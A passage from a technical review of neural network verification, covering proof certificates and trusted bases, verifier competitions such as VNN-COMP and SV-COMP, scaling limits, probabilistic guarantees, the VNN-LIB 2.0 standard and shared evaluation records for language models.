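The certifier that Murray attacked with rounding errors is one such tool. Proving it correct was feasible partly because its method reduces to a single inequality. A verifier that runs branch and bound on a graphics card has far more code, and Isac and colleagues consider it typically infeasible to prove such tools correct. Developers would also have to repair the proof whenever they changed the code, a heavy burden for research software.

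ConstraintFlow and ProveSound are a compromise, because they prove that the rules for computing bounds are sound but not that the code applies them correctly. A developer who invents a new rule can quickly find out whether it is sound.

Proving the certificate checker correct is a more promising compromise, because a checker is much simpler than a verifier and changes less often. Researchers have already written a certified checker in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving properties of them. Isac and colleagues still plan to extend it to the proofs of bound-tightening lemmas. The checking times in the table come from Marabou's own checker.

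### What remains in the trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a result to be believed. Certificates and verified tools reduce the trusted base but don't eliminate it.

| Component | Ordinary verifier | Verifier with certificates | Formally verified tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, bounds and solver | Trusted | Not trusted | Proved |
| Certificate checker | Not used | Trusted, unless proved | Not used |
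| Program that checks the correctness proof | Not used | Trusted if the checker is proved | Trusted |
| Reader for network and property files | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted, unless the proof covers it |
| Match between the formula and the running network | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted, unless the proof covers it |
| Compiler and hardware | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |

A checker should share as little code as possible with the verifier, including the easily overlooked code that reads the files. Suppose a verifier makes the average-pooling mistake and treats overlapping windows as if they lay side by side. A checker that builds its equations from the network file with its own code will probably detect that the certificate does not fit, but one that takes the equations from the same faulty library will accept a valid proof about a different network.

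The formula may also differ from the running network, which is how Murray got false proofs from a formally verified tool. A certificate can cover rounding only if the property it proves allows for rounding.

The compiler and the hardware are probably the smallest concern. A team can easily compile a simple checker with two compilers and run it on two kinds of processor. That would be harder with a verifier that depends on a commercial solver and a particular graphics card.

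A small, stable checker would also be easier to qualify than the verifier, which is the option that Wagner and colleagues studied for NASA.

### How software verifiers check one another

SV-COMP, the yearly competition of verifiers for ordinary software, already asks verifiers to support many of their results with evidence. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) calls this evidence a witness. A verifier that finds a fault supplies a violation witness, which describes how to reach the fault. One that finds the program correct supplies a correctness witness, typically a list of facts that hold whenever the program reaches certain lines. Separate programs called validators then try to confirm the witness.

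A tool gets no points for a correct answer if the rules require a witness and no validator confirms it. It gains 2 points for a confirmed proof and loses 32 for a false one, and it gains 1 point for a confirmed fault and loses 16 for a false alarm. The organisers know the right answer to each problem in advance, so they can penalise a false proof without waiting for another tool to find the counterexample.

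Each validation run in the 2026 competition was short, but validation took almost as much processor time in total as verification. About 1.07 million verification runs used nine years of processor time, or about four and a half minutes each. Another eight years went on 24 million validation runs, at about ten seconds each. There were so many validation runs because several validators check each witness. In 2026 the organisers cut the time limit for validating a correctness witness from 15 minutes to 5, while keeping the verifiers' limit at 15, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem.

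The system has large gaps. It does not support correctness witnesses for the categories of C programs that involve arrays, floating-point numbers or complex memory structures, so a verifier can score in those categories for answering "correct" without any evidence. This affects neural networks, because a neural network written in C consists mostly of arrays of floating-point numbers. For programs that run several tasks at once, and for proofs that a program always finishes, validators check correctness witnesses on a trial basis, and their verdicts do not affect the score.

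Validators are also less trustworthy than a program that adds up inequalities. A correctness witness only gives hints, and the validator has to do the remaining reasoning. CPAchecker, Goblint, Mopsa and UAutomizer compete as both verifiers and validators, so one complicated program is often checking another. Even the organisers do not always know whether a witness is valid, so when they score the validators, they often accept a verdict as correct if at least two validators reach a verdict and at least 75% of those validators agree on it. This rule could hide a mistake that most of them share.

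A Farkas certificate is much stronger evidence than such a vote, but few neural network verifiers can produce one. Ladner and colleagues want VNN-COMP to require proofs eventually. They could introduce proofs gradually, as SV-COMP does with new kinds of witness, by starting with benchmarks of small ReLU networks and scoring the proofs only once several tools support them.

### A verifier written with a coding agent

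Certificates would be especially useful for a verifier like vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people build by telling an AI model what they want instead of writing the code themselves. It combines several known techniques, including bound propagation and branch and bound on a graphics card, with a branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new".

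vibecheck came second at VNN-COMP 2026, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. PyRAT was a distant third with 1,813.6. According to Ladner and colleagues, vibecheck solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track and was one of five tools that do not appear in the table of incorrect results.

This is good evidence that a coding agent can help experts build a competitive verifier quickly. It is weaker evidence of what a beginner could do, because Bak created the verifier nnenum and helps to organise the competition. It also does not suggest that code from an AI model is buggier than other code, since nnenum, which Wehbe and Bak also entered, had 58 incorrect results.

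The result is much weaker evidence that vibecheck is sound. The organisers could check its 1,161 counterexamples by running the networks. They could refute one of its 1,947 proofs only if another tool found a counterexample that vibecheck had missed, and there were probably few such cases. α,β-CROWN found the most counterexamples of any tool, only 21 more than vibecheck. At least six of the missed counterexamples were in SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples. Vibecheck did not lose points for any of them, which is encouraging, but six cases are very few.

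A competitive verifier that takes two months to build could be useful for checking another verifier's results. Such a short development time would make Pothon's suggestion of replacing one highly qualified tool with two independent ones more practical. But vibecheck uses Gurobi and optimises its bounds in the style of α-CROWN, so it is not fully independent of the established tools. A coding model may also have learned from the public code of existing verifiers and repeated their mistakes.

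An assessor who wanted to rely on vibecheck would have a competition score and a large body of AI-written code. If the tool supplied certificates, it would matter much less who wrote the code or how carefully anyone had read it. But adding them would be difficult, because much of vibecheck's speed probably comes from bound propagation. Isac and colleagues have not yet extended their proofs to those methods, and they expect this to be harder than their work so far.

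## How far the tools scale

The version of Marabou that produces certificates works on networks with fewer than 2,000 neurons. Verifiers that return only an answer can handle much larger networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN answered questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It also failed to answer many questions about networks about 2,000 times smaller, so size alone doesn't reliably predict whether a verifier can handle a network.

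### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU neuron whose input lies between 2 and 5 throughout the region is always on. One whose input lies between −2 and 5 may be on or off, so an exact analysis may have to consider both states. Each such neuron can double the number of cases, so *k* of them can produce up to 2^*k* cases.

Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the proof translates logic formulas into networks, much as Manino did for the SAT ReLU benchmark. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every such formula quickly, which most computer scientists believe no program can do.

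NP-hardness describes the worst case. Many real verification problems are far easier, because most neurons stay either active or inactive across a small region of inputs. But nobody can guarantee in advance that a complete verifier will finish on a given network.

### Bounding and splitting a small network

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

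*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

The output is *h*₁ + *h*₂, and the property is that it stays below 2.5. The property holds, since the output never exceeds 2.

The kind of bound propagation that takes the least computation passes an interval from layer to layer. Both *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the output is at most 4. This bound is too loose. The neurons can't both reach 2 at once, because the first would need *x*₂ = 1 and the second *x*₂ = −1.

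CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN, keeps a linear formula in the inputs instead of a bare interval. For any *y* between −2 and 2, max(0, *y*) is at most 0.5*y* + 1, the straight line through the function's two end points. Adding the lines for both neurons gives

output ≤ 0.5(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + 1 + 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The *x*₂ terms cancel, which the intervals could not show. The limit falls from 4 to 3, but that is still above 2.5, so the verifier splits on the first neuron:

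- If the first neuron is off, the output is *h*₂ alone, which is at most 2. The property holds.
- If the first neuron is on, the output is at most (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 1, which can reach 3. The verifier has to split again, on the second neuron.
  - If the second neuron is also on, the output is 2*x*₁, which is at most 2.
  - If the second neuron is off, the output is *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at most 2.

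Two undecided neurons could have required four cases, but the bound settled one branch early, so three were enough. Branch and bound is practical on large networks only when this happens often, so tight bounds are very important.

Loose bounds also get looser as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this incidentally when they split CROWN across two graphics cards and had to use interval bounds for some inner layers. On a digit classifier with two layers, the final bounds hardly changed. With four layers they changed by up to 5.6, and with six by up to 792, which makes them useless.

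### What fills the memory

α,β-CROWN works on many subproblems at once. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, put the number at tens of thousands on one graphics card. For each subproblem, the tool also tunes the slopes of the lines that bound each undecided neuron, and it has to store them.

Those slopes take up far more memory than the network. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights needed about 1,540 megabytes when the tool handled 4,096 subproblems at a time. Dividing the weights between two cards cut peak memory by 34% to 39% for very wide networks when the tool did not split the problem into subproblems, but it saved nothing for the digit classifier. A second card would help there only if somebody found a way to divide the slopes as well.

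Larger images make the problem worse. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes running α,β-CROWN on 1,024 subproblems at a time for a seven-layer classifier of small images, but on only 16 at a time for networks trained on the larger Tiny ImageNet images.

### The 2026 competition

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows how much the benchmarks vary. Its time limits are averages for each benchmark.

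| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Questions | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 27 seconds |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
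| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 10 minutes |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 17 minutes |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes |

The ACAS Xu row shows how the tools have progressed. Ladner and colleagues report that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

An engineer using default settings on a new network should expect a figure below 94%, for two reasons. Almost a third of the questions concern the sentence classifiers, which are tiny, and only 18 concern the largest network. Developers also see the benchmarks beforehand and can tune their tools to them.

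### Why the parameter count misleads

A network's size is only part of what makes it hard to verify. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet they account for 77 of the 209 questions that α,β-CROWN did not settle. Each transformer question lets all 3,072 input values vary, and transformers contain functions that are harder to bound than ReLU. A lattice network can have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the whole input region into small squares. Other questions involve only small changes to the input. Some of the VGGNet-16 questions change a single pixel, and another benchmark moves a robot's camera by a hundredth of a millimetre.

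*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tested eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers. The tools come from around the 2021 and 2022 competitions, so the totals are dated, but the differences between kinds of network are instructive. Each question was whether a classifier was locally robust at a radius of 0.012. The table counts the questions settled by at least one of the three verifiers that run on graphics cards.

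| Networks | Questions | Settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ReLU | 2,500 | 2,308 | 2,180 | 128 |
| Digits, ReLU with max pooling | 400 | 128 | 88 | 40 |
| Digits, tanh | 600 | 319 | 291 | 28 |
| Digits, sigmoid | 600 | 307 | 272 | 35 |
| Photographs, ReLU | 2,500 | 2,364 | 102 | 2,262 |
| Photographs, tanh | 600 | 497 | 3 | 494 |

On the digits, the tools settled 92% of the questions about ReLU networks and 53% of those about tanh networks, though the networks also differed in other ways. On the photographs, the tools settled 95% of the ReLU questions, but nearly always by finding a counterexample. They proved robustness in only 4% of cases. A high "solved" count can therefore reflect a verifier's ability to find counterexamples rather than to prove robustness.

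No tool was best at everything. VeriNet, which runs on a CPU, settled 556 of the 600 questions about tanh networks for digits, while the GPU tools together settled 319. VeriNet settled none of the questions about tanh networks for photographs.

### Networks trained to be verifiable

Certified training can make a network easier to verify by keeping its bounds tight. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University tested how much this helps on six image classifiers trained this way. The test allowed the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 questions per network.

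| Photographs and radius | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

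In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 questions timed out. Run one after another, those failures alone would take about 35 days.

Verification of the CIFAR-10 networks timed out much less often at the larger radius, although larger regions might be expected to be harder to verify. Training for a large radius probably simplifies a network enough to make it easy to verify. It also reduces accuracy, to 57% instead of 84%.

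The timeouts also make it impossible to tell which of the first two networks is more robust. The standard network was proved robust on more images, but if both networks were robust on every image that timed out, the wide one would be robust on 74.6% of the images and the standard one on 72.6%. A team that chose between them by the number of proofs might pick the less robust network because it was easier to verify.

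More time helps only up to a point. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) notes that the number of questions α,β-CROWN solved in the 2025 competition levelled off after about five minutes. Better algorithms seem more promising. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds a step to α,β-CROWN that tries out neurons before splitting and records what each choice implies for the others. On image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters, this proved more properties in less time on all four benchmarks, and the step took at most 6% of the running time.

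### Parts of language models

Researchers have applied verifiers to parts of language models, but mostly to check properties that are far from "the model gives safe answers". The competition's sentence classifiers are an early example. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that classifies the list.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's internal state as a short list of features with readable labels and then rebuild the state from that list. If the rebuilt state is wrong, the labels may describe something the model is not computing. The property they verified is that, for every internal state in a given box, the rebuilt state differs from the original by at most δ in each coordinate.

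The largest verified component was an autoencoder with 131,072 features for Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The verified autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, have only 16,384 features. An autoencoder has just one nonlinear layer, so the verifier can multiply together the matrices on either side of that layer without storing the full set of possible feature values. This reduces time and memory for the Llama autoencoder by a factor of about 64. A typical check took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

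When the researchers replaced one word with a synonym, attacks on the first Llama layer they report found a typical error of 0.055, and the verifier proved a typical upper limit of 0.225. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the figures were 0.187 and 1.935. In each case, the true worst-case error lies between the two figures. The limit is looser for rephrased sentences because the autoencoder keeps only its 32 strongest features, and for nearly all of the 131,072 features, the verifier could not determine whether they were among those 32 in the larger box.

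The limit rises steeply with the size of the box. On the sixth layer of GPT-2, a much smaller model, the typical limit was 11 for a box of radius 0.01, 320 for 0.1 and 51,200 for 0.5. The last of these is a valid guarantee but has no practical use.

These proofs also start in the middle of the model. Ladner and Althoff found that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so they ran a set of paraphrases through it, recorded the internal states and drew a box around them. They proved the property for everything in the box, but did not prove that every paraphrase leads to a state inside it. They propose to verify a model block by block, checking that each block's outputs fit inside the next block's box. For the layer they measured, the box would have to be about five times larger for the outputs to fit.

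Other projects have made similar compromises:

- *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether findings about attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another, survive small changes to the input. In the second layer of GPT-2, its method certified 47.9% of 480 queries at a radius of 0.001, while CROWN certified 0.2%.
- *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in a model the size of GPT-2 with a short symbolic program for handling quotation marks, and proves properties of it over 1,280 prompts. The proof does not cover the original GPT-2.
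- *BlockCert* (2025) gives proven limits on how strongly some layers of TinyLlama can amplify a change, but combines them with errors measured on sample prompts. It explicitly disclaims a guarantee for all inputs.

### Giving up completeness

An incomplete verifier scales better because it can stop after computing bounds. If the tool is sound, "proved" still means that no input in the region violates the property. However, an incomplete verifier returns "unknown" more often. In the 2026 competition, the baseline tool SuperSimple proved 544 properties without splitting, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982.

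### Guarantees with a probability attached

NNV has a mode that works on networks of almost any size because it only needs to run them. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe its use on large networks that outline regions in lung X-rays, where exact analysis is out of reach. It relies on conformal prediction, which in its basic form has three steps:

1. Draw *m* inputs at random from the region, run the network on each, and compute a score for how far the output lies from a predicted value.
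2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at position (*m* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit.

A new input drawn in the same way has a score within the limit with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 samples and α = 1%, the limit is the 990th-lowest score. If every output within that limit is acceptable, a new random input violates the property with probability at most 1%. This probability also averages over possible draws of the 999 samples, so an unlucky draw can give a limit that is too low.

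Showing that a network has a 1% chance of failure is very different from proving that it never fails. The SoundnessBench networks would almost certainly pass a probabilistic test, because they are wrong only in tiny regions around their planted points. The probabilistic guarantee also does not hold if an attacker chooses the input. A competition results file does not mark a probabilistic result, or SobolBox's "unsat" answers, as weaker than a proof.

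Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that does hold against an attacker, but for a different classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and one class wins with probability at least *p*, where *p* is more than one half. Then the smoothed classifier returns that class for every input within a distance of

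*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If σ is 0.25 and *p* is 99%, *R* is about 0.58.

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a large network, so the tool estimates a lower limit from a sample of noisy copies of the input. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance, often at 0.1%. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so the system has to use the smoothed classifier in operation and run the network many times for each decision.

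The distance *R* also allows less change than its size suggests, because it is the straight-line distance over all the input values together. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, an *R* of 0.58 allows all the values to change at once by only about 0.01 each. For a VGGNet-16 image, which has 150,528 values, it allows about 0.0015 each.

### How many tests are enough

Testing scales to any system that can run, and the strength of the evidence can be calculated. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent test, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. This rule gives the earlier figure of 3,000 test problems for a false-proof rate of one in 1,000.

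The 95% means that if the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, a clean record like this would occur at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3/*n* need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

For very low failure rates, the required test time becomes impossibly long. To support a rate below one failure in a billion hours, a common target for catastrophic aircraft failures, a team needs three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running continuously. If a single failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours. Any change to the network that could affect its behaviour restarts the count.

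The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and representative of actual use. A thousand slightly altered copies of one photograph are not a thousand independent tests. Unrepresentative tests are worse. Suppose a driving network passes three million tests, all in daylight, and the team concludes that it fails less than once in a million. If a tenth of its real driving is at night and it always fails in the dark, the true rate is one in ten. Another three million daylight tests would halve the claimed rate, even though the true rate would still be one in ten.

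## Whether tools can share models, properties and results

Because no verifier is best on every kind of network, a team with several networks will probably need several verifiers. It may also want one verifier to check another's proofs.

Checking one tool's result against another's works only if both tools interpret the verification problem in the same way. If both report that a property holds but one has misread the property file, the team has one proof of the property it cares about and one of something else, and it can easily mistake the agreement for confirmation.

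### From the trained network to the verdict

An engineer typically trains a network in a framework such as PyTorch, exports it to an ONNX file, writes the property in a VNN-LIB file, and gives both files to a verifier. The meaning of the network or the property can change at each step.

An ONNX file describes the network as a graph whose nodes are operators, such as matrix multiplication, and whose edges carry arrays of numbers called tensors. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counts 193 operators. Their exact meaning depends on the version of the operator set, or opset, which the file records. Most verifiers interpret these operators with their own code, outside the framework that trained the network, and *TorchLean* (2026) links this to a risk of "semantic drift".

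If a verifier rejects an operator it does not support, the team loses only time. The average-pooling fault in auto_LiRPA was far worse because the library accepted the operator and computed something else. A verifier may also receive a malformed file. According to ONNX's security documentation, loading a model does not run the format's checker, so each tool has to call the checker explicitly.

Mistakes are easier to make in the property file. Suppose a network takes pixel values from 0 to 255, and an engineer wants to allow changes of up to 2 brightness levels. Researchers often scale pixels to lie between 0 and 1 and write this limit as 2/255, or about 0.008. If the engineer copies that figure into the file, it allows changes of less than a hundredth of one brightness level. The verifier will probably prove the property, but the proof covers no digital image except the original.

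An engineer can also get the logic of the file wrong. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, which must satisfy every assertion in the file. A classifier with three classes fails if either wrong class beats the right one, so the two conditions belong in a single assertion, joined by "or". If the engineer writes them as two assertions, an input counts as a counterexample only if both wrong classes beat the right one. The verifier can then correctly answer "unsat" for a network that misclassifies inputs in the region.

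Even the counterexamples that tools return are not fully standard. A counterexample file in VNN-COMP should contain the network's input and output. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues found that some tools left out the output or gave one that differed from the reference program's, so the researchers ignored all the reported outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

### Four defects in VNN-LIB 1.0

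The competition adopted VNN-LIB in 2021, and Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet*, explained its design. For the toy network whose output is the absolute value of *x*, the assertions would be:

```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.5))
```

X_0 is the input and Y_0 is the output. The operator comes before the two values it compares, so the last line means that the output is at least 1.5. No input between −1 and 1 produces such an output, so the right answer is "unsat".

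Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, identify four defects in this format:

- It has no formal syntax. Developers wrote their own parsers, which accept incompatible variants of the language. Agate's parser, for example, could not read strict inequalities such as "less than" when its developer entered it in the 2026 competition.
- It allows only one network, with one input tensor and one output tensor.
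- It has no numeric types, so the author cannot specify whether the verifier should use 32-bit arithmetic or exact real numbers.
- It has no defined meaning. No formal rule turns a query into a precise mathematical problem, so nobody can prove that a verifier treats queries correctly.

Some benchmarks work around the limits of the format by changing the network. In a benchmark about steering a taxiing aircraft, the permitted output depends on the input, which the format could not express. The benchmark's network therefore has an extra connection that copies the input into the output, and a further layer that computes the condition. A benchmark about power grids builds sines and cosines into the network for a similar reason. Another benchmark concerns database indexes that consist of a tree of small networks, where one network's output selects the next. It replaces the tree with a single larger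 network, trained separately, so a proof about the benchmark network is not a proof about the original index.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia announced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard in December 2025. The new version has a formal grammar, and developers can use ready-made parsers instead of writing their own. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) reports that these parsers run between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers.

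A query now declares its networks before it makes assertions about them. This allows questions that compare two runs of the same network, such as whether the output can ever fall when the input rises. After a line giving the language version, the query is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1])
  (declare-output B float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [1])
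  (declare-output D float32 [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

For the toy network, A = −1 and C = 0 is a counterexample, because the outputs are 1 and 0. The "equal-to" line marks both declarations as referring to the same model file, so the verifier can reuse bounds from one copy in the other. A similar line, "isomorphic-to", covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Queries can also refer to several inputs and outputs or to values inside a network, but they still cannot contain a sine, so the power-grid benchmark would need the same workaround.

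The label "float32" requires 32-bit arithmetic, and "[1]" gives the shape of the tensor. A type checker rejects a query that compares values of different types or refers to an element outside the declared shape. The query's author may instead use the type "real", which permits the verifier to treat the network as a formula over exact real numbers, even though the result may be unsound for the running program. Roy and colleagues included this option because they did not want to exclude the many verifiers that work this way. The label shows which guarantee the query's author requested, but it doesn't make any verifier sounder. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic should refuse a "float32" query, but the language cannot enforce this.

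Defining the meaning of a query was harder because the network is in a separate file, in a format that keeps changing. Roy and colleagues solved this with what they call a network theory, a list of things that any model format has to define:

- the number types it allows and how it represents tensors
- how arithmetic and comparisons work on those types
- what counts as a model, and how to refer to a value inside it
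- which mathematical function each model computes

They define VNN-LIB in terms of this list. A query with assertions *a*₁ to *a*ₖ about models *M* is satisfiable exactly when

there is an input *X* such that *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ are all true of *X* and *M*(*X*)

Here *M*(*X*) stands for the values that the models compute from *X*. When a new ONNX version changes an operator, somebody has to update the network theory for ONNX, but VNN-LIB stays the same. The verifier reads the opset version from the model file and should report an error if a query's models use different versions.

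Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant that checks definitions and proofs mechanically. The Agda version is good evidence that the standard's syntax, types and meaning are consistent with each other. It does not show that the C++ parser or any verifier follows the standard.

### ONNX still has no formal definition

A query in VNN-LIB 2.0 is only as precise as the network theory behind it, and ONNX has no formal definition of what its models compute. Two verifiers could therefore read the same query correctly but interpret an average-pooling layer differently.

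The ONNX community formed a working group, SONNX, in 2024 to define a subset of the format for safety-related systems. Its members include Airbus, Thales and the French research organisation CEA. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) called SONNX "still embryonic", and Roy and colleagues write that it had announced no release date as of 2026.

The group has made some progress in two papers, both accepted in 2026 and described in Critical Software's *Dependable AI*. One specifies each operator twice, as a mathematical function and as an implementation, and proves that the implementation matches the function. The other does the same for the graphs that connect operators. Developers can test faster programs against the resulting verified reference program. Such a test on overlapping windows would have exposed the auto_LiRPA fault without a planted counterexample.

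### Adoption in the 2026 competition

All 24 benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions of VNN-LIB. This shows that benchmark authors were willing to adopt version 2.0, but it is weaker evidence that verifiers support it, because they could fall back on version 1.0 for any feature they didn't support. Four benchmarks in the optional extended track, with 50 questions each, came only in version 2.0. The table shows how many of those questions each tool settled.

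| Tool | Cruise control | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Monotonic ACAS Xu | Multimodal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| vibecheck | 49 | 38 | 50 | 50 | 187 |
| PyRAT | 49 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 139 |
| CORA | 0 | 32 | 47 | 0 | 79 |
| NNV | 19 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 69 |
| n2v | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39 |

The other seven tools settled none, in some cases because their developers did not enter them. Every answer on the monotonic and multimodal benchmarks was a counterexample, so those columns show that a tool could read the query and run the networks, but not that it could prove that a property holds.

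In the cruise-control results, at least one question received both a proof and a counterexample. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 questions, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. No tool lost points, probably because the counterexample was borderline and the competition's rules accept both answers in such cases. An engineer who got conflicting answers from two of these tools would have to find out whether the cause was rounding, a bug or a difference in how the tools interpreted the query.

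### Asking a verifier what it supports

Version 2.0 also defines a standard command, "supports", that makes a verifier report its capabilities. A verifier's developer can therefore adopt the new language without supporting every feature. For example, the verifier can report that it accepts only queries about a single network. A team can then rule out an unsuitable tool before using it.

The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports. For each release of a verifier, a program installs the tool, runs the command, records the answer and removes the tool. Users can search for verifiers that support operations such as polynomial arithmetic and convolution. The records contain only what each tool reports about itself, and nobody has tested whether the answers are right. For example, a verifier built on the faulty auto_LiRPA could accurately have listed average pooling as supported.

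Ladner and colleagues plan to move the competition entirely to version 2.0 next year and to run every tool through the standard commands. Roy and colleagues have also received a proposal for a common certificate format, which would let one independent checker serve many verifiers.

### One specification for several verifiers

VNN-LIB is a low-level language, so to state local robustness around every image in a dataset, an engineer must specify a separate region for each image, and a dataset may contain millions. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* argues for higher-level languages that can refer to a dataset directly and connect the network's property to the surrounding system.

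CAISAR is an open-source platform of this kind. The user writes a specification once, and CAISAR translates it into queries for different verifiers. It reads networks in ONNX and the older NNet format, as well as support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier. Its internal format covers only part of ONNX.

Before version 2.0, CAISAR could express properties involving several networks but could not pass them to verifiers that accept only one network. The announcement *CAISAR release 2.0* describes a solution for certain patterns of specification. CAISAR generates a new ONNX file that contains all the networks and part of the specification, and an ordinary verifier can analyse this file as a single network.

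This makes many more properties available to existing tools, but users must also trust CAISAR's translation. Roy and colleagues object to merged files because the system doesn't run those files. If CAISAR mistranslates a specification, it may also send the same wrong query to every verifier, and their agreement would not reveal the error. A team could check for such errors by writing a few of the queries by hand and comparing the answers.

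### Shared records of language-model evaluations

Evaluations of language models have no equivalent of VNN-LIB. Two evaluations often share only a benchmark's name, which does not specify exactly what the model is asked. For example, evaluators have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to different evaluation harnesses.

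Each harness also saves its results in its own format. The three best-known harnesses are HELM, lm-eval-harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. An Inspect log can hold the task, the settings, the scores and the full exchange for each test item, but other harnesses cannot read it directly. Batzner and colleagues found 31 formats in the results they collected.

Their remedy is a common record, also called Every Eval Ever, which the EvalEval Coalition of researchers launched in February 2026. It has five parts:

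- who ran the evaluation, and whether they developed the model
- which model they tested, and through which service or program they ran it
- the settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the outputs are
- the scores, with the range of each measure and whether lower is better
- optionally, the prompt, output and score for each test item

Converters translate the logs of all three harnesses into this form. One record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore*, for example, shows that grok-2-1212 scored 3.8% on the GAIA benchmark when Arcadia Impact, an outside evaluator, ran it with Inspect version 0.3.87.

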